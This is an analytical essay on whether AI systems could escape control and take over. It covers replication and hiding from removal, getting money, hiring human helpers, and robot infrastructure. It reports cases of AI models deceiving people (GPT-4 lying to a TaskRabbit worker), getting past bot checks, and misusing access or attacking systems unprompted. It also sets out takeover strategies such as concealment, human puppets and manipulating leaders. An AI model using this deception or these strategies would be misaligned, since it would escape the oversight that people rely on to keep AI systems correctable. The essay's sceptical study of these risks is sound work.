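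Where possible, AISI used imitation banks and cloud companies, which made the tests safer but left out real fraud departments. AISI designed the tasks mainly to show what models can't do. A model that fails some of them probably couldn't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail when it has to do them all in order undetected. AISI thought the models it tested in 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself unprompted.

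Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", a weaker rating than they gave persuasion. They based this on two studies, one suggesting that models could replicate and the other that they could not. The models they covered predate the large improvement in hacking that AISI measured in 2026. Better hacking should help an AI get into new computers, but it is less clear how much it would help the AI stay there once people were looking for it.

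A simple model shows why staying hidden matters so much. Suppose that each copy lasts 30 days on average before someone removes it, and makes one new copy every 40 days. It then leaves 30/40 = 0.75 successors. Starting from 100 copies, after ten generations there would be

100 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6

left. If each copy lasted 60 days instead, it would leave 1.5 successors, and the same 100 would become

100 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 5,800

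after ten generations. Twice as much time before discovery makes the difference between dying out and spreading. In practice, the copies would also run out of easy targets and specialised chips, and defenders would learn to recognise them.

This makes Clippy's capture of a billion devices much less plausible than its first escape. Some of its copies would have to survive a worldwide search, and AISI found in its tests that models were weakest at keeping their access. The AI in *AI 2027* avoids this problem because it stays on its developer's computers. It only has to keep the developer from understanding what it is doing, and OpenAI's experience in May and June suggests that this can sometimes be easier than developers would hope.

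### Getting hold of money

An AI doesn't need much money to attack a computer network. According to AISI, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 with GLM-5.2. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the model. Money matters more later, when an AI needs enough computing power to improve itself or run many copies.

The clearest recent example of an AI trying to get money is a small, failed attempt by Mythos 5. To publish its booby-trapped software, it needed an account on the website, which required an email address. It looked for a free phone number to sign up for email, found none, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, and carried on.

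One of the most capable models of 2026 could not get the money to buy a phone number, yet it completed its attack. This was a single run in which money was a side issue, so it doesn't measure how much the model could earn if asked to. But it does show that an agent may be able to avoid an expense it can't pay. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol similarly opened accounts with six internet services and got past four checks meant to keep out automated programs.

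Stealing a larger sum may be easier for an AI than earning it slowly, since breaking into computers is now among the things models do best. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in real cyberattacks, but people direct those attacks and presumably keep the proceeds. An AI acting for itself would still have to turn stolen money into computing power before the bank reversed the payment or the cloud company closed the account. A larger theft would also make people search harder for whoever was spending the money.

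### Use and power

Agent-5 doesn't need to steal money, and people have already begun to give real AI systems access to it. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transfers or trades instead of only reading and analysing data. The listings don't show how many people used the tools, how much money passed through them, or whether they worked as advertised.

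AI systems have also spread quickly as advisers and assistants. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026, more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A takeover that depends on AI being in use everywhere would have to account for these regions.

Software can be widely used without having power. Payroll software moves the wages of millions of people every month, but employers decide what to pay and can switch suppliers. An AI agent that makes transfers for a company is in much the same position as long as the company sets its limits, checks what it does and can take its access away. It would start to gain power if it could use that access for its own purposes without anyone noticing, or if removing it would do the company too much harm.

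These two dangers need different evidence. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI systems can misuse access for weeks before the people responsible understand what is happening. It is much weaker evidence that people can't remove a misbehaving system. OpenAI quarantined the main model and delayed some of its most important training runs, which was surely expensive, but the model was for internal research and had no customers. Withdrawing a system that a bank uses to approve payments would be harder, because the bank would need people who still knew how to do the work.

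Researchers have done less to assess this slower route. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until they can no longer follow or correct them. They left the passive kind out of their assessment. In the accounts by Christiano and by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose control largely through such delegation, so a model's score at hacking or copying itself would be a poor measure of how close people were to losing control.

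## Does the change answer the objection that software cannot act on the physical world?

People who make this objection doubt an AI's reach, its practical knowledge or its independence from people. The newer scenarios answer the doubt about reach well, but they answer the other two less well. How much that matters depends on whether a scenario ends with AI systems ruling people or with everyone dead.

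### Power that works through other people

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the most dangerous people in history did their damage with words. Dictators conquer countries by giving orders that other people carry out. An AI that can write and speak might do the same, so its lack of a body doesn't make it harmless.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky based his argument on the number of AI systems rather than on the example of great leaders. He assumed an AI no cleverer than a skilled person who works from home on a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever built the first one could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He asked readers to imagine that many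 skilled people on another planet, connected to us only through the internet and trying to bring down civilisation. He argued that anyone who would worry about them should worry about the AI systems too.

The estimate depends on a forecast of what the first such system would cost, which could be badly wrong. Karnofsky also saw that most of the copies would run in a few places that people could attack or switch off. They would need what he called an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build things. They might use deception, threats or promises of good treatment later to get people to buy land and rent servers for them in the people's names. The headquarters would then officially be human property, and the authorities would have no obvious reason to inspect it. It might eventually have enough allies and weapons that governments would hesitate to attack it,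 as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

AI systems have begun to use hired people for small tasks. In tests before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents book people for errands and other physical jobs. Neither example shows an agent running a physical project from start to finish. Having someone collect a parcel gives an agent a limited ability to act in the physical world, but a secret factory would take thousands of coordinated jobs, done by people who never tell each other what they are working on.

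An AI might need fewer helpers if it chose them well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that in a government or company with a strict hierarchy, an AI need only influence the leaders, who can direct everyone below them. A dictator, for example, might help an AI in exchange for new technology or an advantage over his rivals. People in a modern state also often receive their orders through computers. A police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen will usually make the arrest without asking who entered it.

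One critic of these scenarios thought that history's conquerors were poor models for an AI. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers through their physical presence, speeches and personal achievements, and it isn't clear that text or video could inspire the same loyalty. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its accounts, and if it acquired territory, they could blockade it. The critic pointed to Vladimir Putin, who has a large state and an army but still struggles to impose his will on his neighbours.

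The same critic doubted that an AI would learn to manipulate people at all, but that doubt now looks misplaced. AI systems have since beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' opinions, although the effect mostly wore off within months and none of those strangers became followers of the AI.

Readers of Understanding AI, a newsletter, also argued about loyalty. One noted that an industry exists to make many people believe false things and act on them, and doubted that humans were a safe "air gap", a physical separation that protects a system. Another answered that such movements hold together because members enjoy each other's company, and asked whether software could start one from nothing. The second reader granted that QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, could easily have begun with a bot on a forum.

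The claim that software can't act physically is therefore wrong as it stands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. What an AI can do through these channels depends on which actions people allow. A better version of the objection would be about how much influence an AI can gain and how long it can keep it. People who unknowingly work for an AI may stop when they find out, and a front man may decide to take charge himself.

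### Instructions and skilled hands

Even an AI with willing helpers has to know what to tell them to do. The critic who doubted an AI's charisma also doubted that a lack of intelligence was what held back most technical projects. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Engineers need special materials, precise machinery and many rounds of testing, and they learn some things only by doing the work. Scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, but progress hasn't clearly sped up.

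The critic also rejected a popular comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level within about a day by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs through self-play, but a scientist can't learn how a new material behaves that way.

One reader replied that in many industries, measures such as price improve steadily as people put in more effort. That is a fair point, but much of that effort goes into making the product repeatedly, which is the kind of practice the critic said an AI couldn't skip.

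Most newer scenarios need less invention than the protein story did, so an AI can hire people who already have the skills. It might still use beginners, because an experienced technician is more likely to recognise what the work is for, but beginners are also more likely to get it wrong. Researchers can test whether an AI could help beginners do the work well.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of language models and the others with only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is about four people in the first group and five in the second, so the difference is very weak evidence of which kind of help was better. The interval around the estimated benefit was also wide, and the results are consistent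 with the models giving either no help or some.

The clearer result is that nearly everyone failed, whichever kind of help they had. Correct instructions don't give a beginner manual skill, and someone who has never seen an experiment go well may not notice when it is going badly. Talking a relative through a computer problem over the telephone is hard for a similar reason, since the helper can't see the screen and the relative doesn't know which details to describe.

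The trial used mid-2025 models, and later ones may be better teachers. An AI directing its own helpers would also have more control than a chatbot that waits for questions. It could watch each step through a camera, much as Agent-5 directs workers through smart glasses in *AI 2027*, and correct mistakes that a beginner wouldn't think to mention. It could also keep only the few helpers with talent.

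Numbers could make up for some of the failures. If each beginner had a 5.2% chance of finishing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of 13 would finish is

1 − 0.948¹³ ≈ 0.50

or about even. But the AI would have to equip and supervise 13 people, find out which of them had succeeded, and hope that none of the others talked. For a longer project the numbers get worse quickly, because the person who succeeds at one stage may be no good at the next.

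The lack of practical knowledge therefore mainly slows an AI down and risks exposing it. The AI can get ordinary work from tradespeople, but if it needs something nobody has made before, the experiments take time and the people doing them may become suspicious. A takeover that lasts several years can absorb more of these delays than one that lasts a week, provided people don't use the time to stop it.

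### What nanotechnology had supplied

Scenarios in which an AI hires people make it harder to answer the doubt that it could act without them. In *Transcript*, a record of a question session after Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast *Bankless*, a listener asked how an AI could put people's atoms to another use without somebody to act on its behalf, when even in Yudkowsky's doomsday scenario it had relied on humans.

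In the protein story, the AI needs people only until the molecular machines work. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the writer Alexey Turchin asked what could replace those machines. He argued that an AI could kill everyone without robots, but it would also destroy itself because its electricity would stop. It could also rule the world without robots if it left people alive to do the work. To survive without people, an AI needs infrastructure that runs without them.

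Turchin listed five things that nanotechnology would provide if it worked as its supporters imagine. The table shows each one with the problem an AI would have without it.

| What nanotechnology would supply | The AI's difficulty without it |
|---|---|
| Concealment until the final attack | People see the robot factories and attack before they are finished |
| The death of everyone at once | Survivors have time to retaliate |
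| Operation without humans | Anyone who destroys the electrical grid endangers the AI |
| Construction within weeks | The first powerful AI loses its head start |
| Much better computers with their own energy supply | The AI depends on a few data centres, and rival AIs soon become as intelligent |

Persuasion and hacking can help with some of these difficulties, for instance by delaying an attack on the factories or slowing down a rival, but they don't generate electricity or make chips. Turchin thought much of the scepticism about AI risk arose because many people considered both nanotechnology and superintelligence unlikely, and the combination even more so. So he wrote a scenario for a world in which neither is possible.

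In Turchin's scenario, the AI begins by taking over one country secretly, through human puppets. It might be the hidden adviser of a dictator or the real author of a winning candidate's campaign. Turchin doubted that it could start by taking control of nuclear weapons, because the people who look after them are cautious and worry about hackers. The AI then builds robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones that can operate machinery designed for people. Turchin expected chip factories to be the hardest part and guessed that the work might take about a year. Finally, the AI attacks the rest of the world with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones.

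The second stage is the weak one. Turchin wrote that the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world's, and he admitted that hiding it could be difficult. Suppose that it starts at 1% of that size and doubles every year, the rate that *AI 2027* gives for an early robot economy. To grow a hundredfold it needs

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

doublings, or more than six and a half years. All that time it would be importing ore, using enormous amounts of power and appearing in satellite photographs. A smaller base might be enough if the attack destroyed everyone else's industry, but the AI would then be relying on a few factories that it could not easily replace.

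One reader of Turchin's piece gave a better answer, that the AI might be able to gain its independence without plotting in secret. If it could design a data centre that robots maintained, companies would happily buy one and help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. The robot part of the economy would then outgrow the human part, much as in accounts of gradual disempowerment, and people might experience this less as a war than as eviction by a powerful landlord.

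*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. But an AI with enough influence could use persuasion to shorten the wait, encouraging leaders to build data centres, relax regulation and invest in robotics, much as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. The paper adds that an AI too weak to disempower humans might strike a deal that benefited both sides, but would probably honour it only until it was strong enough to take over.

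Persuasion can therefore bring independence closer, though somebody still has to invent and build robots that can do the work. A comment on Understanding AI quoted the claim that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. Such repairs are a good test of independence because each one is different. A robot that assembles the same part all day can have it delivered in the same position, but a robot repairing a power line after a storm has to work wherever the line fell.

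A more reckless AI might kill people first and rely on what they left behind. Some readers of Turchin's piece imagined one robot with a room full of equipment and rooftop solar panels, building a second robot from old car parts, then a third and a fourth. Others replied that each crude copy would be less reliable than the last, and that the robots would wear out before they could make new chips. Power might be the smaller problem, since solar panels last for decades. One defender suggested that the robots could use slower, simpler chip-making machines, which people avoid because they cost too much at scale. Nobody in the exchange could show that this would work, and an AI that could wait would be taking an unnecessary risk by killing people first. One participant made the same criticism of the *Terminator* films, in which the AI starts a nuclear war before it has enough robots to replace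 the factories it destroys.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Even an AI with robots would need a way to kill everyone. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether that was possible. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, and set aside whether it would want to.

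The researchers found that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They considered disease a more plausible threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To reduce eight billion people to 8,000, a disease could spare only one person in a million. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find another way to kill the people in them.

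Carbon dioxide emissions would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and the team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce them while evading international monitoring.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but not impossible. The AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and a way to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought the attempt would fail if any one of these was missing. Persuasion and hacking could provide the concealment and perhaps control of the physical systems. Vermeer's team began as sceptics,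 but their last requirement matches Turchin's point about infrastructure.

An organisation that works on existential risk replied that the study had asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI would likewise only need to show that resistance was hopeless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it wanted.

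The reply is right that a study of extinction can't show how likely a takeover is, but its example is less convincing. The Germans already had an army in the Netherlands, and the question is how an AI would get the equivalent. The Dutch also regained their country five years later, because others had kept fighting. An AI that decided to rule first and kill later would have to prevent such a reversal the whole time in between, while people still ran its power stations.

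An AI that waited until it controlled governments could order people to build its robots, whereas a secret group of AI systems has to build them out of sight. Waiting would therefore probably give an AI a better chance of becoming independent, if it got that far.

### Harm that people can recover from

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a mechanism that causes harm from an outcome that lasts forever. They count extinction, permanent disempowerment and a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover as such outcomes. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster is not yet evidence for any of them. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents could attack a company without instructions, but their activity fell sharply when test runs ended.

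The distinction also applies to slow losses of control. People who hand decisions to an AI have not permanently lost power if they can still replace the AI or change the arrangement. Even if they went a long time without regaining control, that wouldn't prove they were unable to.

They also write the total risk as a sum of two parts. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe that AI helps to cause, *q* the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, and *g* the chance that a permanent outcome arrives without any such catastrophe. The total is

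*c* × (1 − *q*) + *g*

The paper gives no estimates, so the following numbers are invented. If *c* is 10%, *q* is 95% and *g* is 3%, then

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.035

or 3.5%. Only half a percentage point comes from catastrophes. In this example, a proof that humanity would survive and recover from any plague or war would be welcome, but most of the danger would remain, because it comes from people losing control without a disaster. With other numbers the catastrophes could matter more. The formula can't say which numbers are right, but it does show why reassurance about extinction doesn't automatically extend to disempowerment.

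### A last step that every route shares

The same kind of arithmetic shows what a writer gains by adding new ways for an AI to begin. Suppose that an AI has one route through the early steps, perhaps by hacking, with a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that it then has a 5% chance of keeping its infrastructure running without people. The chance that it manages both is

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

or 1.5%. Now give the AI four more routes through the early steps, such as theft, blackmail, a political puppet and a profitable company. Each has a 30% chance, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

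1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

and the chance of the whole takeover becomes 0.83 × 0.05, or about 4.2%.

The additional routes have nearly tripled the danger. But another fifteen would add less than one percentage point, because the total can never exceed the 5% chance of the last step. Better robots would make a much bigger difference. If they doubled the chance of the last step to 10%, the total with five routes would also double, to about 8.3%.

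The early nanotechnology story did not have this limit. Its machines gave the AI power over people and also replaced them, so anyone who believed in the machines did not need a separate explanation of how the AI would replace people. Writers who dropped nanotechnology could describe several ways for a takeover to begin that were more believable, but they no longer had a single invention that was supposed to carry out the whole takeover.

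The calculation is too simple in one respect, because the chance of the last step depends on how the AI reached it. An AI that governs a rich country has a better chance of building robot factories than one that hides on stolen phones. The overall chance of success can't exceed the chance of completing the last step by the most favourable route. That favours scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which the AI gains power openly and people build the factories for it.

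### Ruling people and outliving them

Disempowerment has a different last step, in which the AI stops people from taking back control but can leave them in their jobs.

The doubt about reach has little force for that outcome. Governments and companies already turn written instructions into physical work, and an AI that controlled the instructions could use the same workers, police and machines. It would still have to gain that control and keep it, and the evidence on persuasion and hacking doesn't yet show that it could. The AI's lack of practical knowledge matters even less, because the electricians who have that knowledge would still be there.

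An AI's dependence on people remains a weakness, since electricians can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. But they have to know that something is wrong, and enough of them have to act together. Most people in a large organisation never meet whoever is at the top, and they keep working through changes of leadership they dislike. If the AI also paid well and kept the shops full, many would see no reason to risk their jobs. Robots might have taken over the work by the time they changed their minds.

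Causing extinction is harder at every point. Human helpers are useful to an AI only while they don't understand its purpose or wrongly believe they will survive. An attack also has to reach people who have isolated themselves, and hired help is least useful there. A lack of practical knowledge would slow the development of any new weapon and might expose it, although the RAND study suggests that this doesn't guarantee protection.

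The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone soon and survive is that it would need people to run the infrastructure it depends on. It would still need them however skilled it was at persuasion and cyberattack. But this protection lasts only as long as power stations, mines and chip factories need human workers, and companies have good commercial reasons to reduce that need whether or not any AI encourages them.
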